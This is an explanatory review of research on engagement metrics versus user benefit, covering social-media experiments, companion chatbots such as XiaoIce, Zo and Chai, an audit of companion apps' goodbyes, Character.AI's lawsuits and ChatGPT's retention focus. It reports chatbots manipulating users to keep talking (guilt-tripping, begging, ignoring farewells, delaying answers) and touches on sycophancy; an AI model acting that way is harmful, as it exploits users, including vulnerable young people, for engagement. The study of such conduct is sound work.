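The bonus improved people's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, as much as deactivating Facebook did. The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The limits improved well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

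The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use at the start of the pandemic. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of poor self-control rose. But their surveys guided people through setting the limits, and they expect that just offering the tool would have had less effect. Short videos have also spread since 2020, so the 31% estimate may not apply to today's apps.

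The brief distinguishes between features so enjoyable that people would want to allow themselves more time with them in future and features that make people want to restrict their future use. Both kinds increase time spent, so both would pass an A/B test that measures minutes. To tell them apart, a company would have to find out whether people would choose in advance to have the feature.

### Students who would pay to remove TikTok

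When one person leaves Facebook, their friends are still there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, investigated what people would want if everyone left together. In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok or Instagram:

1. How much would we have to pay you to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on?
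2. How much would we have to pay you if we were also asking the other participants at your university to deactivate?
3. Would you need to be paid, or would you pay, for all participants at your university, including you, to deactivate?

The students' answers could have real consequences. For the first question, the researchers would choose some students, draw a price at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept, so students had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers also promised to carry out the joint deactivation at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students.

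*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary for policymakers, gives the average answers. A negative number means students would pay to be without the platform.

| Value of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To a user, while everyone else carries on | $55 | $47 |
| To a user, when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| To a user, compared with everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 |
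| The same comparison, with non-users included | −$43 | −$9 |

The standard way to value a product is to ask users how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. This suggests that TikTok is worth $55 to its average user, but the same users would pay $24 to have it gone from their campus. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one to leave is $55 worse, at −$79. Even a student with perfect self-control is therefore right to stay while the others do.

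Fear of missing out was the most common main reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished were gone, cited by 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. The researchers also asked about map apps, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or were reacting to how the questions were asked. Only 5% wanted a world without map apps.

Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on its presence, so a minority with strong feelings pulled the average below zero. For TikTok, 60% of users put a negative value on its presence, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Perhaps some users would like a month off TikTok if their friends took one too, but would not want it to disappear for good.

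Some students may not have believed that a joint deactivation would happen. In the 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students put the chance of a joint Instagram deactivation at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued Instagram's presence even less, so disbelief probably did not create the result. It is less clear whether the result extends to older people, whose social lives may depend less on one campus.

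### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

The economists found that people often use more than they want to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a company could cause this even if it wanted only to make its users happy, because it can see what they consume but not whether they are glad of it. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees guests emptying a bowl of crisps and keeps refilling it, though some of them would rather have the bowl taken away.

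In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app. After each item, such as a post or video, the impulsive self may go straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the deliberate self can decide whether to leave. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, for as long as that self still wants more.
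- *W* is what the person could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self enough to carry the person on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A simplified example shows the effect of *p* by itself. Suppose someone follows a friend's link to a video without deciding to visit the site, and only impulse keeps them there. They view 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) items on average, which is 2 items if *p* is 0.5 and 10 if *p* is 0.9. If each item gives them a benefit of 0.7 but takes time worth 0.8 to them, they lose 0.1 per item. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore increases engagement fivefold and also increases their average loss fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.

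A deliberate self who expected this would never open the app. The full model therefore also covers content that is worth opening. The person first enjoys the items they wanted, and then impulse may keep them there when they would rather be elsewhere:

items per sitting = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

benefit per sitting = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the person wants two items on average. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more moreish but no better.

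| *p* | Items per sitting | Benefit per sitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none (a visit would last 11) | none (a visit would cost 5) |

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, as a product's moreishness (its pull to keep going) increases, the company sees sessions get longer until the user suddenly stops coming. They prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. This weakens the argument that people abandon products that are useless to them, because in the model they leave only after the company has used up everything they gained from visiting.

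Even that assumes people can predict how long they will stay. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, the control group underestimated its future use by about 4%. Someone who expects *p* to be 0.75 when it is really 0.9 will keep visiting and be worse off after each visit.

Session length and retention can move in opposite directions because people differ in what else they could be doing. Suppose 100 people visit daily when *p* is 0.5. *W* is 1 for half of them and 1.5 for the other half, who have better things to do. Both groups gain from visiting, and each person consumes 3 items, for a total of 300. If the company raises *p* to 0.75, the first group still gains a little, but the second would now lose 1.5 per visit and quits. The average session grows from 3 items to 5, but the number of users halves, so total use falls to 250 items. A team that looks only at session length would call this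 a success. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend watching for longer sessions combined with fewer users.

Impulsive use can benefit people, because content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the person's benefit is greatest when *p* is about 0.29 and falls to zero at about 0.85. In this case, a company that eliminated all unplanned use would make its users slightly worse off.

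In the model, engagement can also rise without benefit rising when impulse plays no part, because content can hold people longer by taking longer to give them what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. Suppose the short video is worth 6 to the viewer and takes time worth 1, so the viewer gains 5. A series of four videos worth 2 each takes time worth 4, so the viewer gains 4. The series gets four times the views and is still worth watching, but it leaves people worse off than the short video would have.

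A company can't tell from behaviour within a sitting whether people are staying because they want more or because they can't stop. For other evidence, it could ask people how long they had meant to stay, or insert a suggested break and see how many leave. Those who still want more will carry on, but those staying only on impulse will often leave. The company could also survey people after each sitting. If satisfaction rises with the length of the sitting at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to put down.

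The model assumes that every item comes from the same mix and that people don't change, so it leaves out the habits that Allcott and colleagues measured. This work includes no estimates of *p* or *q* for a real platform. The model is useful because it shows that a company could make this mistake without being greedy or careless.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed inferring value from users' behaviour rather than equating the two. In their approach, value is like intelligence or depression in psychology, which researchers cannot observe directly. To infer it, a company needs a measurement model, which sets out how value affects each action and how the actions affect one another. It also needs at least one action whose meaning it trusts, which they call an anchor.

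They tested this at Twitter on three days of data about notifications, such as a message that several friends had liked a tweet. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The button also had to meet three conditions: pressing it must be informative about value whatever else the person did, no other action may depend on pressing it, and pressing it must mean the same thing whatever the person did beforehand.

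Presses of a single button can be used to estimate how often people value the notifications they reply to or open. As an invented example, suppose people press the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value and never on those they do. If they pressed it on 5 of 1,000 notifications they replied to, then 50 were unwanted and they valued the other 95%. If they pressed it on 70 of 1,000 they opened, then 700 were unwanted and they valued only 30%.

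The second conclusion could be wrong, however, because people often have to open a notification to judge it. If people press the button on 20% of the unwanted notifications they open, 70 presses imply that 350 were unwanted and that people valued the other 65%.

Milli and her co-authors ran into this problem when their first full model left out the link between opening a notification and pressing the button. The model estimated a 32% chance that someone valued a notification they had clicked on, below the 50% the researchers had assumed before looking at any behaviour. After they added the link, the same data gave an estimate of 65%, so a click now counted as evidence that the person valued the notification. In the final model, a reply was stronger evidence, with an estimate of 93%.

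A company using the method must still decide what value means. Choosing "See less often" as the anchor defines value roughly as not being annoyed. Milli and her co-authors rejected likes as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They also had to make rough assumptions, including that people valued half the notifications that Twitter's software chose and none of those it sent at random.

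Milli and colleagues tested their measure by checking whether the results made sense, for example whether a retweet counted for more than a click. They did not judge it by whether it increased engagement, since its purpose was to differ from engagement. Checking that results make sense is a weak test, because a model can match its designers' expectations and still be wrong. They suggested stronger tests, such as comparing the measure with survey answers or checking whether more people quit when Twitter ranked by it. In a later Twitter experiment, Milli asked people directly what they wanted to see.

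When people can't tell that an assistant's answer is wrong, the assistant would need a different kind of anchor, a trusted signal that may have to come from someone who can check the answer.

### Systems that learn from the user

Kleinberg and colleagues kept the user fixed while the company changed the content. On real platforms, what people do also affects what they see later. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this widens the gap between behaviour and value. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly about those reactions. It then shows people more content that provokes them, which produces more data of the same kind.

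Lerman presents no new data but draws on MusicLab, an earlier experiment in which people listened to unknown songs ranked by previous downloads. Songs that got an early lead attracted more listeners because of their position. Identical versions of the site ended up with different hits, and a song's quality, measured separately, was a poor predictor of its popularity. A high count can therefore reflect what the system showed people first.

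*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what a user would have to do to correct such a system. In the model, the user deliberately chooses whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines for how long. The system learns from each choice and tries to maximise engagement. To get better recommendations later, the user has to turn down tempting ones now and lose whatever value they offered.

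Suppose the tempting kind of item is worth 4 to her and the better kind 5. If enough other users really prefer the tempting kind, the system will favour it unless she resists. Shirali shows that resisting benefits her only if she takes into account more than 5 ÷ (5 − 4) = 5 interactions. If she is less patient than that, she will accept the tempting items and the system will keep supplying them. The closer the two kinds are in value, the more patient she must be for resisting to benefit her.

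A small "not interested" button makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. She can partly engage with the item in front of her and still tell the system that she wants something else. If the tempting items hold her attention twice as long as the better ones, and the nuisance of pressing the button is set at 0.5, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

Shirali applies the idea to chatbots. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot could keep people talking by affirming everything they say, even if this delays their progress. If the chatbot's maker earns more from longer conversations, the engineer and the person in therapy have to steer the chatbot themselves. The model assumes that people know what each kind of conversation is worth to them, but this may be least true in therapy.

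Another approach is to have the system work out why people do things. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that observes someone's computer use and looks for motives that would connect scattered actions. For example, a student who wants to learn a subject might still have ChatGPT do her homework because she has taken on too many other commitments. An agent that looked only at her behaviour would offer to do more homework, while one that understood the reason might set aside time in her calendar for studying.

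Zhao and colleagues tried the agent with 12 people after observing their computers for at least four days. Participants judged that its proposed actions met their underlying needs significantly better and were just as useful immediately. In a separate test, people rated its inferences much deeper than those of an existing method but slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3). Twelve people are too few to establish much, and an agent that acts on a wrong inference about someone's motives could be worse than one that just follows instructions. Few people may want software that watches their screens for days.

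### Which causes apply to a tool that answers questions

There are at least five separate reasons why use can rise without a matching rise in benefit, and they do not all apply equally to an assistant:

- Impulse carries people past the point where they meant to stop. It should be weaker in an assistant than in a feed, because a question has an answer and the next question does not start by itself. An assistant that ended every answer with a tempting offer to continue would bring some of it back.
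- Habit makes today's use increase tomorrow's. It can apply to an assistant, since people may get used to asking before they have tried to think of the answer. But a habit is not harmful in itself, and it may simply mean that someone has learned where to get help.
- Social pressure keeps people on platforms they wish did not exist. Someone who asks a tax question alone is more like a user of a map app than a user of Instagram. Pressure could still arise at school or work, where people may feel they have to use an assistant because their competitors do.
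- An unresolved need makes people continue or return because they have not yet got what they came for. This applies directly to an assistant. It is why Bing's faulty results increased searches, and why assistant B in the tax example had users on Tuesday.
- Misjudged quality leads people to keep using something because they think it is better than it is. It also applies directly to an assistant, because people often ask about things they can't check. The fall in what people would pay for Facebook after a month away is consistent with this cause, but does not isolate it.

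The two causes that matter most for answering questions do not involve weak self-control. A timer would not help someone whose tax return is incomplete, and would probably make things worse. This also limits how far Kleinberg's advice about retention applies to assistants. In that model, people who come back have decided that the visit is worth their time, but so had assistant B's users on Tuesday.

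### What people's choices reveal

Many economists would object that people know their own interests better than any researcher does. On this view, called revealed preference, people's choices are the best evidence of what they want. By this reasoning, people who spend two hours a day on an app when they could be doing something else must value it, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why their own judgement should count for more.

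People can use something more than they would like and still be much better off with it than without it, and some of the evidence supports this. In the *Digital Addiction* sample, most people said their phones made their lives better, and only 19% said worse. Allcott and colleagues estimated that poor self-control cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks. That is small compared with the roughly $50 that students wanted for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, though the two studies covered different people and apps. The 2026 brief cites estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans.

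But people in these experiments also made choices that conflict with their use. They set limits without being paid to, and gave up money to keep the tool that enforced them. Someone who believes in revealed preference has to decide whether the limit or the extra half hour shows what the person really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues favor the deliberate choice, and most people would probably agree when someone sets a limit and is later glad they did. This is still an assumption, because plans can be too strict and an unplanned evening may turn out well.

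The TikTok study raises a different problem, one that arises even when no one is impulsive or mistaken. A student's choice to stay shows only that being on TikTok is better than being the one person who isn't, which can be true even if TikTok doesn't make students better off.

The experiments therefore support only a narrower claim about revealed preference, that people who keep using a product usually prefer it to the alternatives they have at that moment. This is a reason to doubt that a popular product is worthless, but not a reason to believe that a version people use for longer is better.

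## Companion chatbots adopt long conversations and return visits as goals, 2014 to 2026

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a chatbot to keep people company. Its designers judged it by conversation-turns per session (CPS), aiming for a high number. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) explains that older measures did not suit a companion. A success rate works for software that books flights, but someone who wants to chat has no task to complete. The Turing test checks whether people mistake a machine for a human, but they can make that mistake without growing attached to the machine.

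They also set out how many turns to expect from each kind of system:

| System | Expected turns per session |
|---|---|
| Web search | 1 |
| Personal assistant | 1 to 3 |
| Task-completion system, such as customer service or travel planning | 3 to 7 |
| Social chatbot | 10 or more |

A search engine fails if it doesn't find the page on the first attempt. An assistant may have to ask a question or two before answering, and a travel-booking system needs several turns to collect dates and names. In all three, more turns than expected usually mean something has gone wrong. People come to a social chatbot for affection and a sense of belonging, so Shum and colleagues wanted it to keep them talking if possible. By these standards, Assistant B's nine turns on a tax question are too many for any of the first three systems, but one fewer than a social chatbot should have.

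This aim affected even simple requests. In one of their examples, a user asks XiaoIce for the time. The chatbot has the answer but first replies with something related, to draw the user into a more interesting conversation. It gives the time only at the end, which would be poor service from an assistant, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

XiaoIce's sessions in China averaged 23 turns. The longest lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, about four a minute. Shum and colleagues took the high average and the long sessions as evidence that XiaoIce was valuable in people's daily lives. But someone who talks to a chatbot for more than a day without a proper break may be unwell. That one session also added as many turns to the total as 311 average sessions.

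A shorter conversation they describe is harder to judge. A woman who said she was tired wrote to XiaoIce after midnight, and their chat lasted 31 minutes and 34 turns. When her mood sank partway through, XiaoIce asked more questions instead of ending the chat, and she began to talk about her boyfriend. By the end she felt much better and complimented XiaoIce. She may well have needed the conversation more than the sleep, but CPS would have been just as high if she had needed the sleep more.

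### The argument for a long-run average

XiaoIce's designers knew that a chatbot could inflate CPS (conversation turns per session) by repeatedly saying it doesn't understand, which forces the user to send another message. But few people would want to talk to such a chatbot again, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. A useful skill, such as quickly finding the right song, can shorten the conversation but give the user more reason to trust XiaoIce and come back.

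Microsoft therefore averaged CPS across millions of active users, typically over one to six months, and also tracked the number of active users. Zhou and colleagues argued that this ruled out many ways of gaming the metric. They treated a conversation as a series of decisions about which skill and reply the software should use, and looked for the choices that would produce the most turns per session in the long run.

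The number of active users matters because sessions can get longer while people leave, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. CPS can rise even if nobody talks for longer, when people with short sessions quit and drop out of the average.

Together, the two measures should reveal tricks that irritate people enough to drive them away. They are less likely to reveal tricks that people don't notice or habits that people would rather break.

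### Length and ratings in the Alexa Prize

Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams, allowed researchers to compare the length of conversations with how users rated them. People who asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to chat were connected to one of the teams' chatbots. They were then asked to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would like to speak with that chatbot again. Teams had two goals, long conversations and high ratings, according to *Athena 2.0* (2021), a paper describing one of the entries.

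Amazon's *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that the average number of turns jumped twice in 2017 after teams added games and quizzes. Both times Amazon told the teams to remove the games, and it banned games the next year. The prize was for conversation, though people may well have enjoyed the quizzes.

Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, studied more than 200,000 conversations with their own 2017 entry in the competition. The correlation between a conversation's length and its rating was only 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings were part of the problem, because fewer than half of the competition's conversations received one and some people gave high ratings to conversations that had clearly gone badly. Length had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of turns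 in which people said something positive, but also 0.49 with the number in which they said something negative, since a longer conversation has more room for both.

Even so, length proved useful for training. The team built software that chose between possible replies, and trained one version on ratings and another on length. They tested both on replies that users had praised with remarks such as "that's pretty cool", each paired with a random reply. With equal amounts of data, the version trained on ratings chose the praised reply 84.7% of the time and the version trained on length 82.4%. But every conversation has a length, so the team could train the length version on more data, and it reached 87%.

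This is evidence that length carries some information about quality. However, Shalyminov and colleagues had first removed the longest conversations, some of which were long only because people kept repeating themselves. A randomly picked reply is also easy to beat. They did not test the harder task of telling a good reply from one that just prolongs the conversation.

Other results from the competition were also mixed. Amazon's *Conversational AI* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.66 between ratings and a combination of measures. These included turns and duration, but also the range of topics and scores from users whom Amazon had asked to judge how engaging the chatbots were, so length may have contributed little. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) calls the number of turns a strong simple predictor of ratings, but warns that a team that relied on it might end up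 with redundant, annoying replies.

In *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), Paranjape, See and colleagues found that ratings of Stanford's chatbot rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell. They suggested that the chatbot ran out of new things to talk about. If so, a team could raise the average conversation length by keeping people talking after they stopped enjoying themselves.

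### Who talked most to Zo

Microsoft released a relative of XiaoIce called Zo in North America in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) analysed the complete chat logs of 2,000 users from Zo's first year. Judges read each log and decided why the person was talking to Zo. The table gives averages for some of the groups, leaving out people who tried Zo briefly and lost interest.

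| Main reason for talking to Zo | Sessions | Turns per session | Total turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and other skills | 3.3 | 7.5 | 40 |
| Conversation for its own sake | 4.0 | 17.7 | 60 |
| Trolling, or trying to make Zo say something offensive | 4.7 | 18.9 | 72 |
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 | 188 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 | 224 |

Trolls had more sessions than people who wanted a conversation, and their sessions were slightly longer. In one six-day attack, more than 900 trolls sent almost 200,000 messages, or about 200 each. The attack would have looked like a surge of interest if measured only by message count.

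People who wanted friendship or a girlfriend used Zo most. Many in the friendship group complained of rejection or bullying and seemed to be struggling socially and young, although Brinkman and Grudin had no information about users' ages. The researchers thought Zo might have served as a safe outlet for these users, but some reacted very badly when it was inconsistent or seemed unkind. A companion's heaviest users may therefore be the people who benefit most from it, the people it could hurt most, or both.

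The two main measures of engagement, session length and number of sessions, conflicted among Zo's heaviest users. The 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. One possible reason is that Zo remembered almost nothing between conversations, so someone who had confided in it for hours had to start again the next day.

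Part of the pattern may come from the usual 30-minute rule, which splits one long session into two shorter ones when the user takes a long break. Brinkman and Grudin cautioned that their data could not show whether encouraging long conversations would make people return less often. People's reasons for using Zo are also uncertain, because the first three judges agreed on only 20% of the users. Still, a designer who chose the version of Zo with the longest sessions could not have assumed that users would also come back.

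### How Chai trained for longer conversations

Microsoft's designers wanted long conversations and worked towards them largely by trial and error. Chai Research, whose app offers chats with invented characters, automated the search. Irvine and colleagues describe the method:

1. Take a chatbot's reply from the app's logs, along with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Label the reply 1 if the user went on to send at least two more messages, and 0 if not. An earlier version required only one more message.
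3. Train a small language model on millions of these examples to predict the label. This is the reward model.
4. When a user sends a new message, have the main chatbot write four different replies.
5. Score all four with the reward model and send the one with the highest score.

The main chatbot, which Chai had trained on novels and other literature, does not change. The reward model only chooses among replies the chatbot might have sent anyway. Nobody has to judge whether a reply is kind, sensible or true, which makes the method cheap. A reply that comforts someone therefore gets the same label as one that worries them if both lead to two more messages.

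Small improvements in each reply can add up to much longer conversations. If *p* is the chance that the user sends another message after each reply, the formula for videos watched on impulse, 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), also gives the average number of messages the user sends. Raising *p* from 95% to 96.7%, a change too small to notice in any single reply, makes the average conversation 50% longer, from 20 user messages to about 30.

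Irvine and colleagues summarise their results as conversations up to 70% longer and day-30 retention more than 30% higher, based on A/B tests with groups of 10,000 new users. In their detailed results, the largest increase in conversation length is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different main chatbot. The retention increase is relative, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would raise that to 13%.

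In the test that produced the retention figure, Chai compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without requesting another, and the third predicted both.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
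| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. Button presses were a better training signal for retention, perhaps because pressing the button is a deliberate rejection, like choosing "See less often" on Twitter. People may stop chatting because they are bored, but also for unrelated reasons, such as reaching their bus stop.

Chai did not measure whether any of this benefited users. The best evidence of a benefit is that users asked for a different reply about 8% less often with each of the three models, so they probably found fewer replies unsatisfactory. Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, but 84% of the ratings were four stars, so they provided little information. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which could be due to chance.

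### Entertainment as the value

Irvine and colleagues would probably answer that they were measuring the right thing. They say a social chatbot's purpose is to engage and entertain people, and they assume that people who find its replies captivating will talk for longer and come back. On this view, enjoyment is the benefit. People don't expect a novel to end quickly or a film to improve their health, and it would be odd to hold a chat with an invented character to a higher standard. Companions may also offer more than entertainment, since earlier research by the marketing scholar Julian De Freitas and others found that they can relieve loneliness.

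This is a good reason not to judge a companion chatbot by the standards of a tax assistant. But it justifies counting turns only if people stay because they enjoy the conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested that condition at the moment a user says goodbye.

The researchers first checked how often users say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. The researchers then had a language model play the user in six popular companion apps. It exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, repeating this 200 times per app. Two people classified the responses.

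In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the responses were manipulative. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed to need the user, and others ignored the goodbye. The share was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellness and gave no manipulative responses.

The study could not establish where this behaviour came from. A company might have asked for it, training for engagement might have produced it, or the models might have learned it from human dialogue. Chai had published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest share of the five, so that kind of training does not necessarily produce clingy goodbyes. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can avoid them.

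To test whether such responses work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. The chatbot replied with one of six randomly chosen responses, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these responses, or a plainer neutral one, and said how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

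| Response to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

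All five manipulative responses kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing had the largest effect, about 1.0 standard deviations for time and 1.3 for messages. The other four increased time by about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times is for messages, from an average of less than a quarter of a message per person.

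Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot promised one more thing, and anger helped explain the extra messages, some of which told the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after the goodbye. Users repeated that they were leaving in about three-quarters of them, and were simply being polite in 43%. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those promised one more thing were more curious than those given a neutral farewell, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. It made no difference whether they had been talking for 5 minutes or 15.

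These results challenge the expectation of XiaoIce's designers that tricks would lower a long-run average because people would get annoyed and leave. That may be true of begging and grabbing, which made people much more likely to say they would quit. But the most effective response did not make them more likely to quit than a neutral one. A company that tested it against both session length and short-term retention could easily conclude that it had improved its product.

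However, the participants in the experiment were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who needed to be elsewhere. They also met the trick only once, and people might tire of it if the chatbot used it every night. Those who stayed a few extra minutes after saying goodbye may still have enjoyed the conversation before it. The study undermines the assumption that every additional turn reflects enjoyment, but it leaves open how much of their total use of a companion people are glad of.

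### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

Character.AI, one of the apps in the audit, let people create characters and talk to them. Its users included many children and teenagers. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that one of them, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's chatbots. His mother sued the company, and other families followed. Character.AI settled these cases early in 2026, so no jury decided whether the product had caused the harm.

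A boy who talks to a chatbot because he is in crisis raises its session length and retention just as a contented user does. A company would have to look at what he was writing, or at how he was doing, to tell them apart. This flaw in engagement metrics is more serious than the problem of wasted time, and it remains even if a chatbot's value lies in the enjoyment it gives.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 despite heavy use. Its court filing described "a large and engaged user base", but also high costs, potential liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Monthly advertising revenue had grown from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Computing made up 45% of the company's costs.

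A chatbot's computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. A video site can show one recording to millions of people, but a chatbot has to compute each reply afresh. Suppose a 50-turn conversation costs a company 5 cents in computing and earns 3 cents from advertisements. If both figures double when the conversation doubles in length, the company loses 4 cents instead of 2. In that case, long conversations are bad for the business unless they persuade people to pay or computing gets cheaper. Character.AI also had unusual legal costs, so its failure does not show that companion apps in general cannot make money.

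The remaining assets for sale included records of the conversations. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 42 state attorneys general objected, arguing that the company had promised users it would never sell their data. They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

At an auction in December, a company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Character.AI announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needed court approval. Character.AI said the app would keep running and that users' data would go to the new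 owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

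## ChatGPT is judged by how often people come back, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT shortly before the holidays in 2022, planning to study the data and then shut it down. It had not designed ChatGPT to keep people company. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, said in *Nick Turley*, a 2025 podcast interview with Rachitsky, that he first thought the dashboard was broken and then that the excitement would fade. Eventually he saw that people kept coming back, but he didn't understand why. Every user he talked to gave a different reason for liking ChatGPT, so his first hire after the launch was a data scientist.

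### OpenAI starts counting

In early 2023 OpenAI brought in an audience-measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley called the decision controversial in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's researchers were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration, such as the image generator DALL-E, impressed people, and some asked why it would matter whether anybody used it.

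Turley had a reasonable argument for judging ChatGPT by return visits. He worried early on that it might impress people once and be of no use to them the next day, and return visits were a better test of usefulness than first reactions. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI.

Turley told Rachitsky that OpenAI looked at retention, preferably over three months or so, and did not care at all how much time people spent using ChatGPT. Rachitsky asked him about circulating figures of about 90% retention after one month and 80% after six. Turley would not confirm them but called the real numbers exciting. He also agreed that ChatGPT's retention curve "smiles", meaning that the share of a starting group using it falls at first and then rises as people who had stopped using it return.

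He attributed roughly a third of the improvement in retention to a better model, including its personality, a third to new abilities such as searching the web and remembering facts about the user, and a third to ordinary product work such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. Web search let ChatGPT answer questions it had previously had to refuse, while removing the login made the same answers easier to reach. Both raised retention, so a team looking only at the retention figure could not tell whether the answers had got better.

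### Training on what people prefer

OpenAI also used people's reactions to shape the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process:

1. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses.
2. They give it a prompt and have it write several responses.
3. They score each response on a set of reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
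4. They adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, and repeat.

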